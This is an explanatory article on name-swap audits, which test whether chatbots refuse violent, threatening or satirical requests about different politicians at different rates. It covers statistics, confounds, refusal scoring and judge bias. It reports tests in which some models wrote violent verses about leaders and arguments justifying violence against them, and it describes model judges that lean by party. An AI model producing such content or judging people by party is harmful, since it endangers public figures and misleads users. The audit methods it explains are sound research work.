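# Name-swap audits of how AI models treat violence and threats against politicians

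## What a name-swap audit is and what it can show

A name-swap audit tests whether a language model treats people differently by sending it the same request several times, changing only the person named, and comparing the answers. The fixed wording is the *template*, and the politician, office or institution that fills its blank is the *target*. When the request involves violence, the audit is relevant to concerns that a chatbot might favour one political side and that it might help someone threaten a public figure. Few large published audits put opposing politicians into violent requests, and much of the evidence comes from tests that compare countries or use milder requests.

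Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a satirical verse in which a well-known politician is violently harmed, and the chatbot writes it. The user then changes only the name, to that of the politician's main opponent, and the chatbot refuses. This shows that the model can write such a verse but doesn't always do so. One pair of responses is not enough to conclude that a second try would give the same results, let alone that the model leans towards the opponent's party.

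Chatbots answer partly by chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one, so the same request can produce a verse now and a refusal a minute later. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models in March 2026 for this kind of verse about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions, and for arguments that violence against them is justified. xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote the verse in 35% of tries, more than any other model. If that rate held for every target, trying each of two names once would produce a verse for only one of them a little over 45% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). The true figure is probably lower, because the 35% average can include some targets for whom the model nearly always refuses, but a split like this would still be unsurprising.

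Six of the ten models refused more than 97% of the violent requests. At a refusal rate of 97%, a model will by chance refuse one request in a pair and answer the other about 6% of the time. Such a split is more interesting because it is uncommon, but a user who tries a dozen pairs has roughly even odds of seeing at least one, and users post screenshots of the splits rather than the other pairs.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when given the same prompt repeatedly. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times each at a common setting for randomness, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts received more than one label. Some of this variation is noise in the labelling, and prompts with blunt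 words such as "kill" got slightly more consistent answers than the rest, so answers to violent templates may vary less than these figures suggest.

### From job applications to chatbots

Social scientists studying employers faced the same problem long before anyone audited chatbots. Two real applicants who get different replies also differ in many ways that a researcher cannot see. From about 1970, researchers in Britain avoided this problem by posting written applications from invented people. In the United States, other teams sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, objected that the actors were never quite alike and knew the study's purpose, and that budgets allowed so few pairs that one bad match could skew the result.

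Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, giving each résumé either a distinctively White or a distinctively African-American name. Applicants with White names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 15 for applicants with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, only the names could account for the gap.

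Their results for individual first names show that comparing a single pair can be badly misleading. Employers called back 5.9% of the applicants named Todd and 9.6% of those named Jermaine, so a study of only those two names would have reported a preference for Black applicants. Each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés, and chance could easily produce a gap that large. The real pattern became clear only when the researchers pooled many names.

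Random assignment showed that the names mattered, but not why. Employers might have read a name as a sign of social class, or disliked it because it was unfamiliar. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested both explanations, using birth records to compare the mothers' education and how common each name was, and found little support for either. They could do this because they had three dozen names to compare.

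A politician's name allows much less of this, because there is no set of interchangeable names for Donald Trump. Swapping his name for another politician's changes the office, the record, the degree of fame and perhaps whether someone has recently tried to kill the person, all at once.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave a formal version of the underlying idea, for computer programs that make predictions about people. A decision about someone is fair, by their definition, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Simplified for a name-swap audit, the condition reads:

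P(answer | template, politician A) = P(answer | template, politician B), for every possible answer.

The equation means that, given the same template, each kind of answer is as likely for one politician as for the other. Because both sides are probabilities, one answer per name can neither confirm nor refute it.

Unlike the simplified version, the full definition requires the counterfactual person to differ in the protected attribute and also in everything that the attribute would have caused. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) blurs this by describing the condition as a change in the attribute with "everything else remaining equal". Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. If one of these drivers had been of another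 race, they might have bought a blue car and paid less, so the pricing is unfair even though the insurer never looks at race.

A strict counterfactual about a politician would therefore need a world in which the same person had joined the other party and lived the career that followed, and nobody can run that experiment. A name swap changes only what the model reads. Kusner and colleagues similarly treat changing names on job applications as an intervention on one aspect of race, the *perception* of it.

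The full definition also rests on a causal model, a set of equations describing what influences what. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experimental data cannot in general verify these equations, because infinitely many sets fit the same observations. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that notions of fairness that conflict with the real causal relationships can lead to bad outcomes. The simplified condition requires less modeling, but it assumes that the two requests are alike in every respect that should affect the answer. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) expect equal outputs only where the swap doesn't change the sentence's meaning.

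A chatbot can satisfy the condition and still give bad answers, for example by refusing every request or by writing threats against everybody. An audit that reports only an average over many politicians can miss violations, because harsh treatment of some can cancel out lenient treatment of others.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, applied the idea to chatbots' jokes, swapping social groups rather than politicians. They compared how often a model refused when group A joked about group B with how often it refused when B joked about A. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher when a wealthy speaker mocked a poor target than when a poor speaker mocked a wealthy one. For the same pair, the gap in Grok 4 was 3.8 points.

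### Requests that people lump together

"Violent request" covers several things with little in common, which content moderators have had to tell apart for years. Meta's *Violence and Incitement*, the company's rulebook for posts, makes fine distinctions, some deliberately based on who the target is. Meta counts an expressed hope for violence as a kind of threat, but treats the hope that someone will kill terrorists as not credible unless there is specific evidence otherwise. It lets people repeat a threat in order to condemn it. It removes threats of serious but non-lethal injury against public figures only when they are credible, but removes such threats against private individuals whether or not they are credible.

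A **joke** or satirical verse is usually the mildest case, and a gap there mostly concerns whether the model is even-handed about which politicians' injuries it will joke about. The category is wide, though. The Oversight Board counted a verse as compliance if it contained any violent act, however cartoonish. A **wish for someone's death** is not softened by humor, and a gap would mean that the model expresses hatred of one politician but declines to do so for another.

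A **threat** is a message meant to be sent to someone. If a model will draft one against only one of two politicians, that politician has less protection, and the model should refuse both requests. A gap in jokes, by contrast, could reasonably be closed by allowing both or refusing both. With **help in carrying out an attack**, the gap hardly matters, because a model that gives such help against anyone has failed. Helping against both politicians would be worse than helping against only one.

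Arguments that violence is justified are harder to judge. When Gemini 3 Flash produced them for the Oversight Board, it drew on the right to revolution, social contract theory, just war theory and tyrannicide, all of which are legitimate topics for a politics seminar. Those theories distinguish between a tyrant and an elected leader, so a model that applied them well would not give the same answer for every target. They offer little reason, though, to treat two elected leaders of rival parties differently.

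Sometimes the user isn't asking for violent text. A moderator may paste in a post and ask the model to **judge someone else's threat**. This task often has a right answer, in which case a gap between two politicians means the model is missing threats against one or raising false alarms for the other. After an attack, a user may ask for a message of **sympathy**. The model can fail by refusing, by writing something shorter or cooler, or by adding criticism of the victim. Testers have to account for what happened in each attack, because a condolence for a murdered politician should differ from a note to one with a grazed ear.

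### Different, caused by the name, unfair

Calling the split over the violent verse a double standard involves three claims that each need their own evidence: that the answers differ, that the name caused the difference, and that the difference is unfair.

That the answers *differ* is a claim about what the model tends to do, and it takes repeated tries. At the end of January 2023 an editor at AllSides, a US site that rates the political slant of news outlets, asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring Joe Biden and another admiring Donald Trump, and got only the first. AllSides' *Biased AI?* called this a clear bias. A Twitter user had already reported the same test, so the editor's pair did not stand entirely alone, but two anecdotes give no refusal rate for either name. (They also concern praise and not violence.)

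A name-swap audit can show fairly easily that the name caused a difference in the model's responses, which is unusual in social science. The tester controls every word the model receives, so if they start a new conversation for each request, repeat it enough times and keep the settings fixed, only the name can explain a stable gap. If both requests were made in the same chat, the model's input for the second would also include the first request and its response, so the inputs would differ by more than the name. The audit cannot show that the politician's party caused the gap, because the model also associates the name with everything else it has learned about that person.

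Calling the difference *unfair* is a moral claim that repeating the audit cannot establish. Kim and colleagues regard the refusal gaps they found as a fault, because the model judges the speaker's identity instead of the request. Many comedians would answer that mocking the powerful is more acceptable than mocking the weak, and that the models were roughly right. Holding a company to its own rules can narrow the dispute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the formal framework for how the company's models behave, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented an earlier version as covering every intended reason for refusal. If such a document has no exception for one party's politicians, a gap that really does follow party is a defect by the developer's own standards.

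### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. At that stage it has associations with a politician's name but does not consistently refuse requests. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reinforce the answers that human raters or other models prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. The model usually ends up more likely to refuse some wordings than others, so changing the name in a borderline request can change whether the model refuses it.

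Two further layers outside the model can affect the answer. The company that runs the chatbot usually adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and separate filters may block the request or the answer. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud providers' extra filters and gave every model the same short system prompt, which included an instruction to follow the user exactly. Its figures therefore describe the underlying models, and a phone app may respond differently to the same request.

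Product-wide rules can also make a neutral refusal look partisan. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, Google's Gemini would not answer questions about it. According to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*, the reply cited a general restriction on elections and political figures. Such a restriction might not depend on which politician was attacked, but the only way to find out would have been to ask the same question about another politician.

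The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not a reliable guide to the cause. In the Board's non-violent requests for protest flyers, Claude Sonnet 4 declined four times out of five to write one against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In one refusal it cited a rule against targeting any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote the flyer against Trump five times out of five.

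## Choosing politicians who can fairly be compared

To test whether a model favours one party, a tester has to put real politicians' names into the template. Ideally, the two targets would be a *matched pair*, differing in party but alike in everything else that matters. Real pairs come close at best, and any other difference that could explain an asymmetry is a *confound*. Confounds are a bigger problem for violent requests than for most others, because the right answer can depend on whether someone has already tried to kill the target.

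### What changes along with party

The most obvious difference between politicians is the office they hold. A sitting president commands the armed forces and a former one doesn't, so satirizing one is not quite the same as satirizing the other. The model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends, also matters. A model with a mid-2024 cutoff will probably treat Joe Biden as the current president unless the prompt corrects it.

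Politicians also differ in *salience*, which is how often and in what contexts their names appear in a model's training text. If a name is obscure enough, the model may treat it as a private person's and be more careful about harassment.

Past attacks are harder to match. In July 2024 a gunman in Butler, Pennsylvania, grazed Trump's ear and killed a spectator. Nothing similar had happened to Biden or to Kamala Harris, who soon replaced Biden as Trump's opponent. A tester could instead compare a Democrat and a Republican whom gunmen have wounded, such as Gabrielle Giffords in 2011 and Steve Scalise in 2017, both members of the House of Representatives at the time. But they differ in sex and career. Giffords left Congress because of her injuries, while Scalise, who was already one of his party's leaders, returned to his post.

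Sex and race matter partly because developers train models to avoid hatred of women and minorities. A model may therefore be more cautious with a violent joke about Harris than with the same joke about Trump, even if the joke mentions neither sex nor race.

A model writing satire can use a politician's own violent rhetoric against them. Trump said in 2016 that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters, and Biden told donors in July 2024 that it was time to put Trump in a bullseye. Matching two politicians on violent rhetoric would require scoring decades of speeches, and Democrats and Republicans would not agree on the scores.

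Dead politicians need a separate test because nobody can threaten them. Some, such as John F. Kennedy, were also assassinated, so a joke about someone shooting them refers to a real murder.

### Swaps that change the meaning

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, use the term *asymmetric counterfactuals* for swaps after which nobody should expect the same answer. They studied programs that score online comments for toxicity. One such program rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. The researchers wanted a program whose score barely moves when one identity word replaces another:

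|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here x is the original comment, x′ is the comment after the swap, f gives the toxicity score, and ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. The rule makes sense for "Some people are gay" but not for "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, because "That's so straight" isn't one. Garg and colleagues therefore say the rule should apply only where the right answer stays the same after the swap.

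Ignoring asymmetric counterfactuals can make a program miss toxic comments. When the researchers trained a program to give nearly the same score whichever group a comment named, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original program had caught. One researcher judged that 27 of those involved asymmetric counterfactuals. The new program also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric.

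Garg and colleagues avoided the problem by focusing on harmless comments, since whether a hostile comment is toxic often depends on which group it names. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead used a language model to discard swaps that made a sentence less probable. Testers of violent requests can't focus on harmless text, because their templates are hostile by design.

A template might ask for a joke about the time a gunman shot at the named politician. With Trump's name, the joke makes light of a real attack in which a bystander died, while with Biden's name, the model has to invent the attack and present it as fact. Either problem is a reason to refuse. If the model replies that nobody shot at Biden, the tester may count that as a refusal too. The model could therefore refuse more often for either man without having any preference about party.

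Asking for an openly fictional shooting avoids the false premise, but Trump's version still recalls the real shooting. Other kinds of violence also carry associations for particular politicians. A verse about hanging Barack Obama evokes the lynching of Black Americans, and one about hanging Mike Pence, Trump's first vice president, recalls what rioters chanted at the Capitol on January 6, 2021. A verse about a pie in the face means much the same for nearly any politician, but testers would learn little from it about how a model treats violence.

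### When law or policy justifies a difference

US law gives some politicians special protection from threats. Section 871 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully threaten to kill, kidnap or injure the president, the vice president, the president-elect, the vice president-elect, or whoever is next in line for the presidency. Section 879 does the same for former presidents, major candidates for president or vice president, and various family members. The Department of Justice's *Threats Against Former Presidents, And Certain Other Secret Service Protectees*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, says Section 879 is meant to cover people under Secret Service protection whom Section 871 leaves out. In 2000, Congress raised the maximum sentence under Section 879 from three years to five, the same as under Section 871.

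A threat against Trump and a threat against Obama therefore carry the same maximum sentence. Harris's position is less clear, because neither law lists former vice presidents, though Section 879 would cover her as a major candidate. Neither law lists ordinary senators, but according to the Department of Justice page, other sections may cover threats against other current and former officials. At most, these differences could explain why a model cites a specific law when refusing to threaten a president but not when refusing to threaten a senator. They don't justify drafting a threat against anyone.

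The number of convictions differs much more between the two laws than the sentences do. As of May in fiscal year 2026, TRAC's *Threats against President and successors to the Presidency* lists 18 convictions under Section 871, while its *Threats against former Presidents and certain other persons* lists two under Section 879. If this is because sitting presidents receive more threats, it is an argument for extra caution about any sitting president, including the next one, of either party.

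The First Amendment, however, protects many jokes and angry slogans. *Watts v. United States* (1969) concerned an 18-year-old who told a group at a 1966 rally in Washington that he would refuse the draft, and that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him under Section 871, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, holding that the remark was political hyperbole and not a true threat. The justices relied on the context, the condition attached to the remark, and the listeners' laughter. In 2023 the Court added that prosecutors must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk of sounding threatening (Reason, 2026).

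None of these tests depends on the politician's party. If Americans may joke about one president's death, they may joke about the next one's. A court could still read the same words differently a week after an attack on the person they name, and a model could reasonably do likewise. (Some other countries also punish insults to their rulers, which makes pairs from different countries harder still to match.)

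The case that Reason discusses is close to a real-life name swap. In May 2025 James Comey, a former FBI director whom Trump had fired, posted a photograph of seashells spelling out "86 47" (Roberts, 2026, *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*). "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, and Trump is the 47th president. Prosecutors charged Comey with threatening Trump's life, and his lawyers replied that the post was protected political speech (Associated Press, 2026, *James Comey says seashells post was political speech, not a threat*). The influencer Jack Posobiec had posted "86 46" about Biden in 2022, and Biden's Justice Department never prosecuted him (Tampa Free Press, *Seashells, Kitchen Slang, and Federal Indictment*). Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, answered in an interview that "you cannot compare" the two (quoted in Augusta Free Press, *Todd Blanche flails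 trying to explain James Comey '86 47' indictment*).

The slogans are almost identical, but the speaker, the target and the government that decided whether to prosecute all differ. Comey argues in *James B. Comey Jr.'s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026) that the government selected him as a perceived adversary of the president and left similarly situated people alone. A lawyer quoted by PolitiFact says a defendant must also show that prosecutors chose him because of some arbitrary factor, so a well-matched pair alone would not win the case. A judge has moved the trial into 2027, and Comey's motions to dismiss were still undecided in late September 2026, according to Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026).

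Developers' published rules give little support for treating rival politicians differently. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a goal to prevent serious harm to users or others, and OpenAI sets a red line against using its models to facilitate acts of violence. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists rules from an earlier version against extremist agendas that promote violence and hateful content directed at protected groups, and an instruction to uphold fairness. The rule on protected groups could justify refusing a violent joke that plays on Harris's sex or race while allowing one that plays on Trump's politics. Meta's rules on threats distinguish public figures from private individuals, but both politicians in a pair will normally be public figures.

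A developer could also defend extra caution about anyone who recently survived an assassination attempt by arguing that imitators are a real danger. That rule would have to apply equally to Democrats and Republicans, and a tester can check this by including politicians from both parties who have survived attacks.

### One target, four partners

Suppose a tester asks a model for an openly fictional verse in which a politician gets shot, and repeats the request for each name enough times to rule out chance. The model refuses 71% of the time for Trump. The table gives its refusal rates for four politicians who could be paired with him. All these figures are invented.

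| Partner | Refusal rate | What a headline might claim | What else differs from Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 52% | The model protects Trump more than his Democratic rival | Out of office; no attack like the one in Butler |
| Harris | 70% | The model is even-handed | Never president; a woman; Black and South Asian |
| Obama | 88% | The model protects Democrats more | Out of office since 2017; the first Black president |
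| A little-known Republican senator | 41% | The model treats two Republicans very differently | Never president; far less famous; no attack |

Each headline matches its own row, so a partisan of either side can pick a convenient one. Averaging doesn't solve this problem. The three Democrats average 70%, so the model looks even-handed when they are compared with Trump alone, at 71%. Adding the senator lowers the Republican average to 56%, and the model then appears to protect Democrats more by 14 points, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

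The 30-point gap in refusal rates between the two Republicans is the most informative number, because party can't explain it. It is larger than any gap between Trump and a Democrat in the table, and something else, perhaps fame, office or the shooting, must account for it. Party may also affect the refusal rate, but a comparison of only these five people can't establish that.

Biden is the closest match for Trump in office, sex, race and age. A tester who doesn't need to include Trump could make a fairer comparison between Obama and George W. Bush, who each served two terms and left office long before ChatGPT appeared. They still differ in race, and Bush began the war in Iraq, which may affect how a model writes about violence against him.

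### Ways to improve the comparison

The simplest improvement is to test many politicians from each party, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan pooled many first names. One senator's scandal then has little effect on the average. But traits that are more common in one party don't average out, however many names the tester adds. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) had this problem in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and asked seven models how positive each sentence was about the person. Men made up 75% of the politicians but 90% of those on the far right, and the researchers found that they couldn't balance the sexes without dropping much of the data or unbalancing something else. Pooling hardly works for presidents, because there are so few.

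Adding titles, as in "President Trump" and "former President Biden", keeps a model with an old knowledge cutoff from mistaking who is in office. But the titles don't remove the difference in office, and they draw attention to it. Giving both men the same title would make it false for one of them, and Elbouanani and colleagues rejected sentences with specific titles for this reason. A tester can instead drop the names and ask about "a Democratic governor" and "a Republican governor". This removes any differences between individual politicians, but users rarely complain about how a chatbot treats unnamed governors.

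Same-party pairs serve as a control. If the effects simply add up, then:

gap between parties = effect of party + effect of everything else that differs

gap within a party = effect of everything else that differs

The tester can't simply subtract one gap from the other, because "everything else" is different for each pair. But if Trump and Biden are no further apart than two typical Republicans or two typical Democrats, party isn't needed to explain the gap. In Elbouanani and colleagues' data, the models' ratings of Biden and Harris had a similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the same pattern across sentences. Biden and Harris served in the same administration as well as sharing a party, so a tester who used only that pair as a control would probably underestimate how differently a model can treat two Democrats.

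A tester can also put both names into one template and reverse the roles, much as Kim and colleagues had social groups trade places in a joke. The tester asks first for a verse in which Trump beats Biden in a fistfight, then for one in which Biden beats Trump. Both requests contain both names, so a filter triggered by the word "Trump" affects them equally. The history between the two men is also somewhat symmetrical. In 2018 Biden said that he would have beaten Trump up in high school, and Trump replied that Biden would go down fast. Reversing the roles doesn't remove every difference between the men, however. If the verses involved guns instead of fists, only the one in which Biden shoots Trump would recall the attempt on Trump's life in Butler, Pennsylvania.

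A *placebo name* is the name of an invented or obscure politician, which the tester adds to see how the model responds when it doesn't know the person. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced every politician's name with that of an invented person of the same sex, birth year and country. The models had rated real politicians on the left and in the center more favorably than those on the right and far right, but most of that difference disappeared with the invented names. The remaining difference seemed to follow sex and origin, with slightly higher ratings for women's names and lower ones for Russian and other non-Western names.

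Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. But their control uses invented people, who have no party and also no fame, crimes or cause of death, so it can't separate party from the rest of a reputation. Kennedy and Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge whom the Mafia murdered, were among the real people the models rated most favorably, while Hitler rated far below Trump. Party alone probably doesn't explain any of these ratings, which concern the tone of news sentences and not violent requests.

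For violent requests, a tester could invent politicians and state a party beside each name, making the same imaginary senator a Republican in half of the requests and a Democrat in the other half. Unlike with real politicians, the tester can assign party at random, as Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés. This prevents differences in fame, past attacks and personal record from affecting the results. However, the test measures only how the model reacts to a party label beside an invented name, so a model could pass and still write violent verses about Biden that it refuses to write about Trump.

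## Scoring the answers and telling a real difference from chance

After collecting the answers, a tester has to decide which ones are refusals. "I can't help with that" is easy to label. The label is less clear when the model lectures the user about political violence but still writes the verse, when it replaces the shooting with a pratfall, or when it mocks the politician's speeches in a verse with no violence.

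### What counts as a refusal

Researchers disagree on how to score answers that state a refusal but then do the task, and answers that leave out the harmful content without stating a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if the model writes anywhere that it can't or won't do the task, even if it then does it. A milder answer that doesn't say this is not a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) scores the content instead, so harmful text after a disclaimer counts as compliance, and an answer that stays on topic but leaves out the harmful specifics counts as a refusal. The Oversight Board also scored the content, and counted a verse with no violent act as a refusal.

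Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times for a violent verse about each of two politicians and sorts the answers as follows. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Politician A | Politician B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 48 | 52 |
| Says it won't, then writes the violent verse | 21 | 3 |
| Writes a verse with no violence in it | 6 | 24 |
| Writes the violent verse | 25 | 21 |

If any statement of refusal counts, the refusal rate is 69% for A and 55% for B. If only the verse itself counts, the rate is 54% for A and 76% for B. The same 200 answers could therefore be used to argue that the model protects A or that it protects B, depending on the scoring rule.

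The definition of a refusal can change the results on real data too. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models Larsen tested, the judge labelled 83.1% of the answers as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as full compliance. The refusal rate is therefore 83% or 94%, depending on whether partial answers count as refusals.

Neither definition suits every request. If the user asks for a threat, what matters is whether the model wrote one, since the user can delete any lecture before sending the threat. The lecture does matter if the complaint is that a chatbot scolds people who mock one party. A tester can avoid choosing between the definitions by publishing the count for each kind of answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, label full, partial and non-compliance separately, based on what the model delivered, whatever it said it would do. *Characterizing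 Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a middle category for answers that do the task but add a disclaimer.

Counting outright refusals and substitute answers separately can also reveal a gap that is not visible in a single refusal rate. When Kim and colleagues requested jokes from GPT-4o, it refused outright in 62.7% of cases where a White speaker was to mock a Black target. With the roles reversed, it refused outright in 25.0% and offered a substitute joke in 47.5%.

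Many testers find refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", which is quick but error-prone. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models for decisions about people with mental health conditions, describing each person as either American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused. A phrase search found 71 refusals, and by that count the model refused requests about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as requests about Americans. But the search missed 20 refusals that had a curly apostrophe in "can't", all about North Koreans. Including them raised the ratio to 1.76.

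Some audits discard refusals and score only the remaining text for bias. Kashif and colleagues show that this removes the answers in which the model treated the groups differently. Putting the refusals back didn't help, because the scoring tools that could tell answers apart mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. As a result, the group the model refused more often looked better treated. An audit therefore needs to report each name's refusal rate alongside any comparison of the verses.

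### Human raters and model judges

At least two people should label a sample of the answers independently, to check that the definition is clear enough to apply. The share of answers on which they agree can mislead when nearly everything is a refusal, because two people who wrote "refusal" almost every time without reading would also agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

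A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters each label 94% of answers as refusals, they will agree by chance 88.7% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), so an observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.56. The model judge that Li and colleagues used also matched the human labels on 95% of answers, but its kappa was 0.86 because those answers were more mixed. *Krippendorff's alpha* is similar but allows more than two raters, and researchers usually want it above 0.8. The Oversight Board's reviewers, who labelled answers without seeing each other's decisions, reached an alpha of 0.964.

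These statistics measure consistency, and raters can be consistently biased. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three language models to judge political slant, chosen because their own answers had leaned in different directions. The judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but they rated a deliberately balanced answer 15.5 points left of neutral on average, on a scale where a clearly left-wing answer averaged 50.

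Most large audits use models as judges because tens of thousands of answers are too many to read by hand, but the judge may have the same bias as the model under test. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos and asked whether each was positive, negative or neutral, repeating every statement with different party labels. Adding the Green Party's name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The models also reacted to the names of two centrist parties, whereas human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. Those models are now old, and judging the tone of a vague sentence leaves more room for bias than checking whether a verse contains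 a shooting. But judging whether a joke has been softened or a request partly refused also leaves plenty of room for bias.

To keep the name from swaying the judge, auditors can replace it with a neutral marker before the judge sees the answer. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The study asked seven models to analyze imaginary war crimes and other violations of international law, swapped the countries' roles, and had Claude Opus 4.5 score how unevenly each model treated the two versions. Hiding the countries' names from Claude hardly changed its scores.

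Blinding will probably work less well for satire. Abboud and colleagues gave their towns generic names such as "Eastville", so a judge had few other clues to the country. A verse about a man with a golf resort and a red tie identifies Trump even without his name. Removing every such detail would remove much of the joke and might make the violence harder to recognize. A judge of condolences may also need to know who the victim was.

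A second judge from another company is a useful check. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 chatbot answers, and found that differences between the judges were the largest source of uncertainty in the average rating, at 43.8% of the variance. Such differences matter less in a name-swap audit, because a judge that is strict about everybody raises both politicians' refusal rates and leaves much of the gap between them intact. The second judge in the Abboud study gave markedly higher scores than Claude but ranked the seven models almost identically. A judge that is stricter about one party's politicians would distort that gap more, and adding a second judge with the same bias would not correct it.

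### Small samples, repeats and paraphrases

Suppose the answers are correctly labelled, and the model refused 3 of 10 requests about one politician and none of 10 about the other. If the name made no difference, the three refusals would be distributed at random among the 20 answers. The chance that all three would be about the first politician is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 0.105. The chance that all three would be about the second is the same, so the chance of a split this lopsided is about 0.21.

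This calculation is a two-sided *Fisher's exact test*, and 0.21 is its *p-value*. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Five refusals against none would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. Three against none isn't, but that doesn't mean the model is even-handed, because ten answers per name are too few to detect most gaps.

To plan an audit, a tester can estimate how many answers per name it takes to detect a gap between two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂:

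n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is based on the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real gap (*80% power*). For refusal rates of 94% and 89%, the formula gives about 485, and a slightly more exact version gives roughly 490.

Those 490 answers must be independent, and repeats of one template are not. If the model has refused a template four times, it will probably refuse the fifth time too, so the fifth answer adds little. The *design effect* measures the loss:

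design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same template. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 4.2. Forty templates repeated five times produce 200 answers, but they give only as much information about the model's overall refusal rate as about 48 independent answers (200 / 4.2). Unlimited repeats would raise that number to 50, whereas adding another 40 templates with five repeats each would raise it to about 95.

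Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeats of a question as separate questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the margin of error.

Paraphrases protect against a result that depends on one odd phrase. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends six to ten. But ten wordings of a request for a verse about a shooting still test only one kind of joke. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as a single group when it calculates uncertainty.

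Paraphrases also show how much an answer changes when the name stays the same. Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence of their prompts and found substantial differences in the answers. Swapping two countries in conflict or tension added 1.24 points to the difference on a 15-point scale, while swapping fictional countries, or real ones without a recent conflict, added 0.57. Without the rewording, a tester would have attributed all of the variation to the names.

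Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how freely a model varies its choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. If it would normally begin with a refusal 51% of the time for one politician and 49% for the other, it may now always refuse for the first and never for the second, which makes a trivial difference look like a total double standard.

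### Testing the model or the app

Researchers usually reach a model through an *API*, which lets their software send thousands of requests. People who complain about a chatbot have usually used its app or website, which may use web search and memories of earlier chats in addition to the system prompt and filters. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. On average, the API versions were 3.4 percentage points more accurate and slightly more consistent between runs. Adding system prompts published online did not reliably close the gap.

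None of the nine benchmarks included violent requests, so the effect on refusals could be larger or smaller. Either way, an API audit can't disprove a user's report of what the app did.

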